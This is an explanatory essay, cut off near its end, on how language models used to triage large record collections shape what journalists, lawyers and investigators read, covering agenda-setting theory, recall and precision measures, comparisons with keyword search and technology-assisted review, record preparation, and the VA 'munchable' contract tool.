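# How language models decide which public records people read

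## What it means for a model to set the agenda

Triage means sorting a collection of records to choose which ones people will read. Journalists, lawyers, auditors and investigators have always triaged collections too large to read in full, and many now give the first pass to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can follow a written instruction such as "flag any record that mentions a payment to an official". Suppose a team of four receives a million one-page records. At a minute a page, reading everything would take each member about two years of full-time work. A model flags 20,000 records, which the four can read in about two weeks. The other 980,000 are the excluded records, and in most cases nobody ever opens them. The team will base whatever it later publishes or files in court on the 20,000 flagged records.

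On January 30, 2026, the US Justice Department announced that it had published more than three million pages relating to its investigations of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), in its article *In the DOJ's Botched Epstein Release, Confusion May Be the Goal* (2026), described pages out of sequence under file names like "EFTA00008716.pdf", and newsrooms that narrowed their inquiries out of necessity. The Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal focused on Wall Street and Silicon Valley, and Variety on Hollywood. Journalists made these choices, which determined what each outlet's readers heard about first. A model that does the first pass through the records takes over some of these choices. Researchers in communication and political science have studied such choices since the middle of the last century, mostly in newspapers and city politics.

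### Agenda setting, gatekeeping and the second face of power

The theory of agenda setting began with a study that Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw ran during the 1968 US presidential campaign and published in 1972. They asked 100 registered but uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which two or three things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also measured how much space, time and prominence each issue got in the nine news sources local voters used: four local papers, the New York Times, Time, Newsweek, and the evening news on NBC and CBS. The two rankings of issues were nearly the same, and Weiss (2009), in *Agenda-Setting Theory*, calls the correlation "almost perfect". Weiss also recalls the line by Bernard Cohen that McCombs and Shaw used to sum up their idea, that the press often fails to change its readers' opinions but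 is "stunningly successful" at choosing what they think about.

A match between two rankings doesn't show which one produced the other. Editors might be following their readers' worries, or both might be following events. McCombs and Valenzuela (2007), in *The Agenda-Setting Theory*, concede that the Chapel Hill study gave "only limited evidence of causality", and *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* points out that it compared a single community at a single time. Better evidence came later, from studies that interviewed voters repeatedly and from laboratory experiments. McCombs, in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, describes experiments in which people who had watched heavy coverage of an issue gave it more weight when they rated the president. The later correlations are weaker than the first one, mostly +.50 or better.

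Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, call the evidence mixed but on balance supportive, especially for issues that most people don't encounter in their own lives. McCombs and Valenzuela give the example that anyone who buys groceries notices inflation, while hardly anyone would learn of a budget deficit except from the news. A team doing triage relies on the model even more than the public relies on the news about deficits, because it can't see the excluded records and has only tips and prior knowledge to go on.

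The Chapel Hill study measured the result of many editors' choices. David Manning White's earlier *The "Gatekeeper"* (1950, reprinted 1964) followed just one, the wire editor of a Midwestern morning paper, for a week in February 1949. Three press agencies sent this "Mr. Gates" about 12,400 column inches of copy, and 1,297 got into the paper. White was more interested in the rest, so he had the editor save rejected stories in a box and write a reason on each at one in the morning, when the pages were done. Some reasons were opinions ("He's too Red"; "Propaganda", 16 times). Many were about space, with 168 stories marked "no space" and another 221 that would have run if there had been room. One note reads "I missed this one", an oversight recorded only because the editor kept the rejected stories and looked at them again.

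The wire service editors were gatekeepers above Mr. Gates, and their influence was large. In *'Keeping the Gates' for Gatekeepers*, Whitney and Becker (1982) gave 46 newspaper and television editors in Ohio two decks of 98 story openings and asked them to pick 21 from each. One deck held equal numbers from seven categories of news, and the other copied the uneven mix of a real wire. The editors' picks from the uneven deck roughly followed its mix (r = .71 across the categories). Accidents and disasters made up 7.1% of that deck and 7.3% of the picks from it, compared with 14.3% of the even deck and 20.7% of the picks from it.

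A shared idea of what news is doesn't seem to explain why editors' choices matched the wire's proportions. If it did, the editors should have chosen a similar mix from both decks, but their two sets of choices were virtually unrelated. The correlation rests on only seven categories, and international news didn't fit the pattern, making up 24.5% of the uneven deck but 13.4% of the picks. Still, field data show a similar pattern. Whitney and Becker cite a study of 24 Iowa dailies that all relied on one Associated Press wire, in which the agreement between the papers' mix of news and the wire's was .915. Agreement on individual stories can be much lower. Six small Michigan dailies had only 8 stories out of 764 in common. Editors seem to take from the wire a sense of how much of the news should be about each subject, such as crime or labor.

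Political scientists came to agenda-setting through a debate about how to measure power. In the early 1960s Robert Dahl and others measured it by looking at who prevailed in decisions. Bachrach and Baratz, in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), answered that this method missed half of power, because someone can also hold power by keeping a matter from coming up. In a passage quoted in the textbook *The Nature of Political Power*, A exercises power over B by shaping values and procedures until the public considers only issues "comparatively innocuous to A". One of their cases is a commission in New Haven that never vetoed the mayor's proposals. Dahl took this as a sign that the commission was virtually powerless. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the mayor may have proposed nothing the commission would have fought, which would leave the same record of decisions. They added that those who dominate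 need not be conscious of doing so, so their argument also covers cases where nobody intends to limit what the public considers.

### What carries over to a language model

Setting an agenda doesn't require intention. McCombs uses "agenda" as a purely descriptive word for the pattern that many small daily decisions produce, and a model's million yes-or-no labels produce such a pattern too. A person wrote the instruction, and we need not assume that the model has a stake in which records go unread.

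A newspaper reaches its readers directly, while a triage model reaches only four people and influences anyone else through what those four write. This makes the wire service a closer comparison. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns models that label news headlines, calls this position "evaluative gatekeeping", meaning that a label can shape later decisions even when the model neither writes nor distributes the text.

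Readers can also resist the agenda, up to a point. Months of saturation coverage of the Clinton-Lewinsky scandal did not change how Americans judged the president's performance. McCombs treats this as a limit on media influence, because people decided for themselves that the story was irrelevant. The four team members can likewise dismiss a flagged record that bores them. This only works for records they see, so they can't judge an excluded one for themselves.

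Mr. Gates grew stricter through the night as the pages filled, so a story good enough for the front page at 7:30 might fail at 11. A model that judges records one at a time has no such space limit, and it applies the same instruction to the first record and the millionth in nearly the same way, though it can return different answers to the same request. This consistency is fairer, but it also means the model can repeat one mistake across every similar record. Suppose the instruction asks for payments to officials, and the bribes in this collection were paid as school fees for officials' children. A model that reads the instruction narrowly will miss all of them. Ten human readers would be more careless overall, but there's a decent chance that one of them would question the third school invoice.

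The same concern grows when several newsrooms or agencies use the same model on the same release. Suppose a release has 12,000 relevant records and two teams each use a model that misses one in six. If the misses are independent, both teams miss the same record one time in 36, or about 333 records in total. If both teams run the same model with the same instruction, they may miss the same 2,000, and the second team would find nothing the first had missed. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the general argument to a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan. The argument is that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user separately and still do worse for everyone than noisier, independent judges, because the failures coincide.

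Switching to another company's model may help less than one would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations don't measure overlap in triage, though.

Forecasting differs from document review, and some of the questions may have been in the training data. A surprising outcome also gives every sensible forecaster a large error in the same direction, so even models with nothing in common would show some correlation. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that such findings can change drastically with the baseline chosen for "independence" and with the models and items compared. The two teams probably miss between 333 and 2,000 of the same records.

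### Three ways a model selects

A model can judge each record separately, applying an instruction to the text and returning a yes or a no. Every record gets a label that someone can check later, and the number of flagged records depends on what is in the collection. *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (Hagar, Silver and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar method. Human annotators had found 75 newsworthy uses of AI in 20 trade articles, and five OpenAI models then searched the same articles under the same instruction. The model o3 missed 3 of the 75 and GPT-4o missed 24, though each had 7 false alarms. Both models are old now, but their results show that a user who saw only the false alarms would have had no reason to prefer one to the other.

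In ranking with a cutoff, the model scores each record, and people read from the top until they reach a set score or run out of time. When Hagar and colleagues ran their system on live news for a week, it scored each item from 1 to 5, and a reporter on the beat checked a sample of 20. With the cutoff at 4, the reporter agreed with half of the system's high ratings in the sample, but half of the items the reporter rated high fell below the cutoff. Where reading time sets the cutoff, exclusion resembles Mr. Gates's "no space". If people have time for 20,000 records, record 20,001 stays unread however good it is, and adding records to the collection can push out some that people would otherwise have read.

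The third method is to answer questions by search. When a person asks a question, a search system retrieves a small set of records, and the model reads them and writes an answer. The New York Times's search agent works this way. Most of the collection never reaches the model and has no label or score. The records people read depend on the questions they think to ask. Records that no search retrieves are still excluded, just like those a model reads and rejects.

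Many systems use these methods in sequence. In the live test, keyword alerts picked 89 articles before the model extracted and scored 274 items. The recall of one half measures only how well the model scored those items and doesn't account for articles the alerts missed.

### Measuring a selection

Four numbers from the same table measure how well a selection worked. A record counts as relevant if a competent person who read it would say it should have been flagged. Suppose 10,000 of the team's 20,000 flagged records are relevant, and another 2,000 relevant records were excluded.

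| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Excluded | 2,000 | 978,000 | 980,000 |
| Whole collection | 12,000 | 988,000 | 1,000,000 |

- **Prevalence** is the share of the whole collection that is relevant: 12,000 / 1,000,000 = 1.2%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged records that are relevant: 10,000 / 20,000 = 50%.
- **Recall** is the share of all relevant records that the model flagged: 10,000 / 12,000 = 83%.
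- **Elusion rate** is the share of excluded records that are relevant: 2,000 / 980,000 = 0.2%.

Even a useless selection would have a low elusion rate, because relevant records are rare in this collection. A model that flagged nothing would have an elusion rate of 1.2% and a recall of zero. The excluded pile is also so big that small changes in the rate have a large effect on recall. At an elusion rate of 1%, the pile would hold 9,800 relevant records and recall would drop to about 51%.

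Overall accuracy, the share of records sorted correctly, is an even worse guide. The team's model correctly sorts 10,000 relevant and 978,000 irrelevant records, for an accuracy of 98.8%. The model that flags nothing has the same accuracy, because it correctly sorts all 988,000 irrelevant records.

All four numbers depend on which records count as relevant, and competent people disagree about that. When annotators in the study by Hagar and colleagues rated newsworthiness, their agreement ranged from 0.034 to 0.290, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Annotators should agree more on a narrower question, such as whether a record mentions a payment. Even then, a recall of 83% means 83% of the records that a particular reader would have wanted.

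### Why a wrong flag corrects itself and an omission does not

The table contains two kinds of mistake. The 10,000 irrelevant records in the flagged pile cost the team about 167 hours, or roughly a week for each of the four. That is a real expense, but reading the record is also the cure. Someone opens it, sees that it is a lunch invitation, and moves on. By the end of the pile the team knows its precision without having run any special test. (This assumes that people open the records. A reader who relies on the model's one-line summary may carry the mistake forward.)

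An omission is a relevant record among the excluded ones. Nobody opens it, so nobody can object to its exclusion. The team also can't tell from the flagged records how many omissions there are. If the excluded records held 30,000 relevant ones instead of 2,000, recall would be 25% instead of 83%, but the 20,000 flagged records could be exactly the same. Hagar and colleagues could count the 24 items that GPT-4o missed only because people had first gone through the articles.

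The imbalance also affects how a team adjusts its instruction. After a few days of reading irrelevant records, such as lunch invitations, somebody will tighten the wording. Say the new version drops 6,000 irrelevant records from the flagged pile, along with 2,000 relevant ones. The pile shrinks to 12,000, of which 8,000 are relevant, and precision rises from 50% to 67%. Everyone reading the pile notices the improvement, but recall has fallen from 83% to 67%, and the number of omissions has doubled to 4,000.

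People find some omitted records by luck. A flagged email mentions an attachment and somebody looks for it, a source calls, or a rival newsroom publishes the document. Records connected to something already known are more likely to be found this way, while a record that stands alone is likely to stay unread. To get a fair estimate of how many such records there are, people have to read a random audit sample of the excluded ones.

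## Deciding whether to use a model: what people, keywords and models each miss

The best argument for triage by a model is that the records it excludes would have gone unread anyway. If the team of four spent its two weeks reading 20,000 records picked at random, it would find about 240 of the 12,000 relevant ones, a recall of 2%. The model reached 83% for the same reading time. Even a poor model with a recall of 10% would give the team five times as many relevant records as random reading.

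That answers the complaint that a model leaves most records unread. But hardly anyone chooses between a model and random reading, so deciding whether to use one also requires comparing it with keyword searches, hired reviewers and older software trained on examples. Lawyers have measured the recall of these methods because they must hand relevant documents to their opponents and may have to defend in court how they searched.

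A selection can also make people overestimate how much of a collection they have seen. A team that has read everything a search returned may think it has seen nearly everything, whereas it would know how little it had seen if it had read a random 2% of the collection.

### Keywords

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, measured how wrong that belief can be. The database they studied held just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, for the defense of a large corporate lawsuit. The two lawyers leading the defense wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned these into searches on an IBM system. The lawyers read the results and asked for new searches until they stated in writing that they had more than 75% of the relevant documents.

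Blair and Maron then drew random samples from parts of the remaining documents where they expected to find relevant ones, and the lawyers judged these without knowing that they were samples. Over the 40 requests used for the results, average recall was 20%. This was a maximum, because the unsampled parts could have contained more relevant documents. Average precision was 79%, so about four out of five documents the lawyers opened were useful, and nothing they saw suggested that the search was missing most of the relevant documents.

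The searches failed because people describe the same thing in different words. When the lawyers wanted everything about an accident, they needed documents from critics, who called it an "accident", and from those involved and perhaps to blame, who tended to write "unfortunate situation" or "difficulty". For an investigator this is worse than losing documents at random, because a search for "accident" finds the critics' documents but misses many by the people who may have been at fault. On another topic, Blair and Maron found four more names for a device called "trap correction", including "Roman circle method" and "air truck". They ran out of time after searching for more than 40 hours.

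Requiring more words in a search makes it miss more relevant documents. Suppose a searcher thinks of one useful word with probability 0.6 and a relevant document contains it with probability 0.7. For a second word, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6. If all four events are independent, a search requiring both words finds a given relevant document with probability 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.126, or about one time in eight. Searchers add words because a single word returns too many documents, so the problem gets worse as the collection grows.

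This was one lawsuit more than forty years ago, and search software has improved since. But searchers still have to guess the words, and broad guesses return many irrelevant documents. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) searched an index of scholarly papers for keywords related to language models and got 112,303 results. Only 18,574 of them, about one in six, met its inclusion criterion of evaluating such models. That ratio doesn't show how many eligible papers used none of the keywords. Keywords are likely to miss more when people are arranging a bribe, because they don't try to name their subject plainly as scholars do.

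A language model can connect "unfortunate situation" to the accident if the rest of the record gives enough context, even if nobody thought of the phrase beforehand.

### Software that learns from examples

Lawyers earlier tried to solve the keyword problem with technology-assisted review. Reviewers label some documents as relevant or not, and a program learns which features go with each label and ranks the rest by likely relevance. In continuous active learning, a version of this method, the program retrains as the reviewers work, so the documents most likely to be relevant keep moving to the front of the queue.

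Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack made the best-known case for technology-assisted review in 2011, using results from a 2009 evaluation on 569,034 emails. Between 0.3% and 1.5% of the emails were relevant, depending on the topic. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reports that the results ranged from 86.5% recall with 67.3% precision to 69.2% recall with 88.4% precision. This older software is much harder for a language model to beat than keyword search is. Courts have accepted it for more than a decade, and one has now described a language-model tool as a form of it, according to DLA Piper (2026).

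### A language model on ordinary business email

That tool is aiR for Review, made by the legal software company Relativity. Four lawyers at Redgrave, a US information law firm, tested it on documents from a closed case in which a company had answered a regulator's subpoena. Their results appear in *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026), an issue of the University of Florida's Journal of Technology Law & Policy. The lawyers understood that the tool ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024.

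The main sample was 1,600 documents, mostly emails and attachments. Two attorneys who had led the original review set the reference answers. They split the documents between them, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed. They were instructed not to defer to the tool's labels, which is a weaker safeguard than hiding the labels.

| Tool's label | Documents | Relevant according to the attorneys |
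|---|---:|---:|
| Relevant | 554 | 469 |
| Borderline | 368 | 69 |
| Not relevant | 600 | 10 |
| Junk | 62 | 2 |
| Error | 16 | 9 |
| Total | 1,600 | 559 |

If people read only the documents labeled relevant, recall is 83.9% (469/559) and precision is 84.7%. (A pre-publication excerpt by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, gave recall as 89%.) If they also read the borderline documents, recall rises to 96.2% and precision falls to 58.4%. Leaving the borderline documents and errors out of the calculation gives a recall of 97.5%. Anyone offered a single recall figure should therefore ask how the documents the tool was unsure about were handled.

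The precision won't carry over to a collection where relevant records are rare. About 35% of this sample was relevant, compared with 1.2% of the team's million records. The tool wrongly labeled 85 of the 1,041 irrelevant documents (8.2%) as relevant. At that rate, it would flag about 81,000 of the team's 988,000 irrelevant records, along with about 10,000 relevant ones, for a precision of 11%. Actual precision would probably be higher, since a mixed public release contains many records that are easy to reject, and the 2009 email results show that high precision is possible even when relevant records are rare. But a team that planned for 85% precision could badly underestimate its reading time.

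The tool did less well when the lawyers asked it to sort the same documents by ten specific issues. One issue covered only the year 2023. The tool found all 17 relevant documents but also flagged 76 others, largely because it had no access to the documents' dates. Another issue mostly involved spreadsheets and charts, and the tool picked out only 13 of the 57 documents the original reviewers had tagged for it. For a third issue, the published counts give a recall of 89% and a precision of 64%, although the article prints roughly these figures the other way round.

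The lawyers also tried the tool on workpapers, which at this company were full of templates, checklists and links. The extracted text didn't show which boxes someone had ticked, and the cover pages that explained each document were separate files. After a small sample, the lawyers judged the tool ineffective for sorting workpapers by issue and stopped. They had already removed about 6% of all the documents because the files had no extracted text, too little or too much. The 83.9% figure doesn't cover any of these documents.

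Overall recall can hide a failure of this kind even when every document is included. Suppose the team's 12,000 relevant records are 11,000 emails and 1,000 spreadsheets, and the model finds 90% of the emails but only 10% of the spreadsheets. Recall is (9,900 + 100) / 12,000, or 83%, the same as before, but the model has missed 900 spreadsheets. If the story is about payments, those may be the records the team needs most.

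### "Better Than TAR. Nearly Expert"

In June 2026 Redgrave published *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*, a working paper on a larger and harder test, summarized in the headline "Better Than TAR. Nearly Expert" (TAR is technology-assisted review). The test used 45,004 files from a public archive of opioid industry records. A file counted as relevant only if it showed compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard for US rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, so mentioning opioid sales wasn't enough.

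Redgrave compared two ways of reviewing the files. In one, aiR labeled the files, which took about 18 hours of attorney time, according to Keeling in *Results Are In*. In the other, 24 reviewers spent 1,123 hours reading files in the order suggested by Relativity's older active-learning software. The reviewers worked for the document review company Cimplifi and did not know they were in a study, according to Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026). One expert then labeled a random 1,000 files without seeing anyone else's answers, and found 73 relevant.

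The tool had flagged 64 of the 73 relevant files, a recall of 88%, and the human review had found 47, or 64%. With so few relevant files, the margins of error are wide, from 78% to 94% for the tool and from 52% to 75% for the human review. The tool also flagged more files overall, about 224 of the 1,000 compared with 120, and its precision was lower, at 29% compared with 39% for the human review.

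Cormack and Grossman reanalyzed Redgrave's data and argue that the two recall figures aren't comparable. A file counted as found by the human review only if the older software had suggested it and a junior reviewer had then agreed, whereas aiR only had to flag it. When they treated both systems the same way, aiR's advantage disappeared.

| Who makes the final decision | Recall with aiR | Recall with active learning |
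|---|---:|---:|
| Junior reviewers | 59.5% | 64% |
| The software alone | 88% | 97.2% |

The active-learning software delivered 71 of the 73 relevant files (97.2%), but it put 34,409 of the 45,004 files in front of the reviewers to do so. The reviewers then rejected 24 of the 71, so most of the relevant files that were missed had been opened and misjudged, at least by the expert's standard. This weakens the idea that people will fix a model's mistakes by reading what it flags, because they will reject some relevant records along with irrelevant ones such as lunch invitations.

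The human team's quality check, which sampled the set-aside files in the usual way, missed all this and indicated a recall of 100%. Cameron explains in *Gen AI TAR* that when a reviewer wrongly rejected a file, that decision went back into the software as training data, so the check couldn't detect the error. Testing should cover the whole process, including what people rejected, and not only the software's part.

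The expert's answers could change too. Redgrave showed the expert the tool's reasoning for 151 files that the tool had flagged and the expert had called irrelevant. The expert changed ten to relevant. Cameron points out that nobody can tell whether those changes corrected mistakes or whether the expert was merely persuaded by the tool's reasoning. The exercise could only raise the tool's score, because the expert reconsidered only files that the tool had flagged and they had rejected. With the ten changes, the tool would have found 74 of 83 relevant files.

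### What people can agree on

Cormack and Grossman measure agreement between two people by their overlap, which is the number of documents both call relevant divided by the number at least one calls relevant. In the opioid study, the overlap between the expert and the junior reviewers was 0.322. Earlier studies of professional reviewers found overlaps between 0.158 and 0.350.

Suppose two people each label *n* documents relevant and agree on *s* of them. Their overlap is *J* = *s* / (2*n* − *s*), and the recall of either person measured against the other is *s* / *n* = 2*J* / (1 + *J*). Overlaps of 0.158 to 0.350 therefore correspond to recalls of 27% to 52%, so one qualified reviewer can miss half of what another would flag without either being careless.

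People are also inconsistent in their own judgments. When one state archivist judged the same records at different times, the overlap was between 0.602 and 0.806 depending on the category, which corresponds to a recall of 75% to 89%. Even a system that perfectly copied the archivist's judgment would score no better. A system can exceed this limit by flagging more records than the expert would, as aiR did, but this lowers its precision. The limit depends on the people and the question, since the two lawyers in Blair and Maron's study were almost perfectly consistent when they unknowingly judged the same documents again.

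Small differences between systems therefore mean little when different people judged each system's results. Differences between judges can't explain a gap as large as 20% against 75%, especially since the same lawyers made the requests and judged the results. Before comparing tools, a team should have two members label the same records separately. If their overlap is about a third, agreeing on what counts as relevant will probably help more than buying better software.

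### Who ran the test, and when

Redgrave ran both tests of aiR. Relativity distributes the opioid report through its page *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, where it advertises a 98% cut in review hours and calls the study independent. Cimplifi sells reviews that use such tools. Keeling's post and the two companies' pages don't mention who paid for the study. Staff of Relativity and the related firm Redgrave Data also wrote *Beyond the Bar*, an earlier test of GPT-4 models that found 96% recall and 60% precision in a live case.

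These interests don't make the numbers wrong. Redgrave deserves a good deal of credit for counting close calls against the tool and for giving its data to Cormack and Grossman, who used them to dispute its headline claim. But it has kept its instructions to the tool confidential, so nobody else can repeat the test exactly. Relativity declined to tell Cormack and Grossman how much use a subscription covers or what extra use costs. Cormack and Grossman also have a stake, since they developed the learning methods that performed best in their reanalysis.

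A vendor's figure on its own deserves much less weight. In ChannelBiz's *Syllo and Elite Litigation Practitioners Reveal How Agentic AI Document Review*, the company Syllo claims an average estimated recall of 97.8% over ten reviews, and 100% in some others. Experts often disagree about relevance, even with themselves, so a recall near 100% may mostly mean that the person checking the results applied the same standard of relevance as the system, or that the sample contained few relevant records.

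Published tests also go out of date quickly. Gringras and Salahshoor found that the median paper evaluates models well behind the best available at the time of testing, and that the gap is growing. The Florida study, published in 2026, used a model from 2024. Current models should read difficult text better, but they won't avoid every failure in that study because they still can't use information they aren't given, such as a date or a ticked box.

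*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026), a preregistered study, tested newer models without a vendor. The task was to find research on the social meaning of gaze among 1,131 titles and abstracts. One lead researcher, a team of four trained assistants, and two runs of GPT-5.4 each kept 42% to 45% of the records and found 82% to 83% of the 316 papers later confirmed as eligible. Gemini 3.1 found 84% but kept 57% of the records. Both models found fewer of the eligible papers when given all the records at once.

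The two GPT-5.4 runs used the same instruction and had nearly the same recall, but they disagreed on whether to keep 94 records, 29 of which were eligible papers. Reading everything that either run kept would have raised recall to about 87%. All these recall figures may be too high, because nobody checked the full text of papers that every workflow feeding the review had rejected. On this evidence, a current model and a trained person are about equally good at a difficult first pass, and neither is good enough to do it alone.

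### Choosing a method

If a collection is small enough, people should read all of it. A collection of 5,000 one-page records would take the four team members about 21 hours each. A model is still useful as a second check, to flag records that the first reader may have wrongly rejected.

Keyword search works best for things with a fixed form, such as a name, an account number or an invoice code. It takes little computing power, anyone can repeat it, and it finds every exact match in the extracted text. But it works poorly for finding conduct, especially conduct that people had reason to describe vaguely.

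Software that learns from examples suits a team that can label a couple of thousand records and wants to choose its own cutoff. Cormack and Grossman trained such a program on 2,000 of the junior reviewers' decisions in the opioid data, and it roughly matched aiR. Once they had prepared the text, training and sorting took seconds on ordinary hardware. About 7% of the opioid files were relevant, but a random 2,000 of the team's records would contain only about 24 relevant ones, so the team would first have to find more relevant examples some other way.

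A language model is the better choice when the team can explain what it wants but has few examples, when the meaning is in the text, and when time is short. Taking 18 hours instead of 1,123 is a big advantage for the model even if recall is only equal. The case for a model is weaker for scans, spreadsheets and forms, and for records that make sense only alongside another record.

Combining a keyword search with a model can help or hurt, depending on how the two are combined. Many teams run the keyword search first to save money and give the model only the results. If the search finds half of the relevant records and the model finds 83% of those, overall recall is about 42%, and no improvement to the model can raise it above 50%. If both methods instead search the whole collection and people read whatever either one flags, recall could reach about 92%, assuming the two methods' misses are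 independent. The gain would be smaller if they tend to miss the same records, and the team would also have more to read.

The team can use a different method for each type of record. It could give the emails to a model, search the ledgers for known account numbers, and have people open the scans. Before committing its two weeks, it should try each method on a few hundred records of each type, because a method that works well on email may find almost nothing in a spreadsheet.

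## Preparing the records and writing the instruction

A trial on a few hundred records tests only the text that reaches the model. If a spreadsheet failed to download or a scanned letter turned into gibberish, rewording the instruction won't recover it. For the text that does arrive, the instruction determines what the model flags. The choices of what text to send and what to look for determine most omissions before the model labels anything.

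If 8% of the 12,000 relevant records never reached the model as readable text, they would account for 960 of the team's 2,000 omissions, and the model would have misjudged only the other 1,040. Its recall on the text it could read would be 10,000 / 11,040, or about 91%. Even a perfect model would have left overall recall at 92%. The team can't see this split in its results because unread and rejected records end up in the same excluded pile.

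### How records drop out before the model judges them

An agency may withhold records or forget to send a whole office's files, and a team can do little about that except look for gaps in the file numbers and ask about them. Teams also lose files themselves. A script that downloads 100,000 files over a weekend will run into broken links, and many scripts skip a failed file and carry on. An outdated file can be as bad as a missing one, since the model will judge a contract by terms that have since changed.

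Many public records are scanned images, which text recognition software has to convert into text. When the software fails completely, it produces an empty file, which is easy to detect. Partial failure is worse because the output still looks like text. A faint "$35,000" can become "$85,000", or a table of payments can come out as a list of names followed by a list of amounts, so that the text no longer shows who received what.

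Handwriting often appears on pages that otherwise convert well. A typed memo about school repairs, for example, might have "take this out of the library fund" written on it in pen. The typed part converts perfectly, so the record passes any check on length or quality, but the conversion loses the handwritten sentence an investigator wanted. Many current models can recover some of this handwriting by reading a picture of the page directly, though this costs more.

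Recordings need to be transcribed first. The nonprofit newsroom ProPublica and the Texas Tribune obtained hundreds of hours of unlabeled audio and video from the state's investigation of the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. They ran transcription software on their own systems, and reporters used the transcripts to match related files and reconstruct the day of the shooting.

Text recognition software set to English can turn a page of Russian into meaningless Latin characters. Even when the software reads the text correctly, a team that tests its instruction only on English records won't know how the model handles records in other languages. Euphemisms for a bribe also differ between languages, so English examples may not help much with letters written in Arabic. At a minimum, the team should count its records by language and, for each language, have someone who reads it label a few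 dozen records.

A model can take in only so much text at a time, so programmers sometimes send just the beginning of a long document, even when the full text is intact. If the passage that makes a document relevant is equally likely to be anywhere in it, the chance that the model receives the passage is the limit divided by the document's length, or 10% for a 100,000-character contract and a 10,000-character limit. In practice, the passage's likely position depends on the type of document. A letter usually gives its subject at the top, while a contract's price schedules and side terms tend to come near the end.

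The usual remedy is to split a long document into pieces and flag the whole document if the model flags any piece. This produces more false flags. If the model wrongly flags 1% of irrelevant pieces, and its errors on different pieces are independent, it will wrongly flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, of irrelevant documents that have ten pieces. Pieces also lose their context, since page 40 may mention "the consultant" without the name that appears on page 2. Sending the first page with every piece restores some context.

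### An inventory check

A team can find most of these losses by counting records before and after each step. For example, if a state agency lists 50,000 files in a release, the team can compare that number with the count after each step.

| Step | Records in | Records out | Lost | Reason |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Download | 50,000 | 49,400 | 600 | Broken links |
| Open | 49,400 | 49,100 | 300 | Damaged or locked files |
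| Extract text | 49,100 | 45,600 | 3,500 | Little or no text |
| Get a label from the model | 45,600 | 45,400 | 200 | Errors |
| Confirm that the model received the whole text | 45,400 | 41,300 | 4,100 | Cut off at the length limit |

People often leave out the last row because the model still answers yes or no for a shortened record. A log entry of "45,400 records processed" would be accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it that the model had seen only the start of 4,100 of them.

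If relevant records are spread evenly through the release, a model that never misjudged anything could reach a recall of only 83% to 91%. The lower figure applies if the relevant passage in every shortened record came after the cut, and the higher one if it always came before. But relevant records are rarely spread so evenly. If the bribery took place in 1998 and every file from before 2001 is a poor scan, the 3,500 files without text may contain most of the relevant records.

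Each number in the "lost" column should have a matching list of file names, so that someone can open twenty files from each group and decide whether the group needs recovering. Steps that deliberately change the number of records need their own rows. For example, an email with three attachments may become four records, and removing duplicates reduces the total.

To find extraction errors that counting records won't catch, the team can divide each file's character count by its page count and look at the lowest results. If a full page of type yields only 40 characters, the extraction almost certainly failed. The team should also compare a few extracted texts of each file type with the originals.

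### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and, by its own count, had about 76,000 contracts in 2025. That February, an executive order gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, started work on March 17 for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group then run by Elon Musk. By the next day he had written the first version of a tool to find contracts the VA could cancel. The code called these contracts "munchable". ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and the flagged contracts from a source and showed them to half a dozen experts on AI and procurement.

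The tool made two passes over each contract. In the first, a model from OpenAI extracted ten details, such as the vendor, a description and the total value. In the second, it classified the contract as munchable or not. The second pass didn't use the extracted details, because the code sent the opening of the contract again instead.

Both passes stopped after 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. ProPublica notes in its separate analysis of the prompt that OpenAI had models that could take more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia said the only option was an older model VA had already contracted for. That may explain the limit, but the tool could still have sent the model each contract in pieces.

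The model got many contract values wrong. It put about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, which would add up to $37 billion, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Sorting the results by value would have made the repeated figure obvious. In some cases the model had an outdated version of the contract, and in others it picked up an irrelevant number from the page. The model didn't need to extract the values at all, because USASpending, a public database, already had accurate ones.

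The instruction was long and vague. Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a reprint of ProPublica's analysis, includes its wording. The model was not to flag direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse, or "necessary consultants", a term Lavingia never defined. It was to flag anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care" and any services that VA employees could easily take over, though it had no information about what those employees could do. It flagged internet service for VA offices on both grounds.

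Parts of the instruction also conflicted. It listed "healthcare technology management", which commonly includes looking after medical equipment, as something to flag but exempted "maintenance of critical medical equipment". It also exempted 17 kinds of audit and inspection, but the model still flagged many contracts for this work as "soft services".

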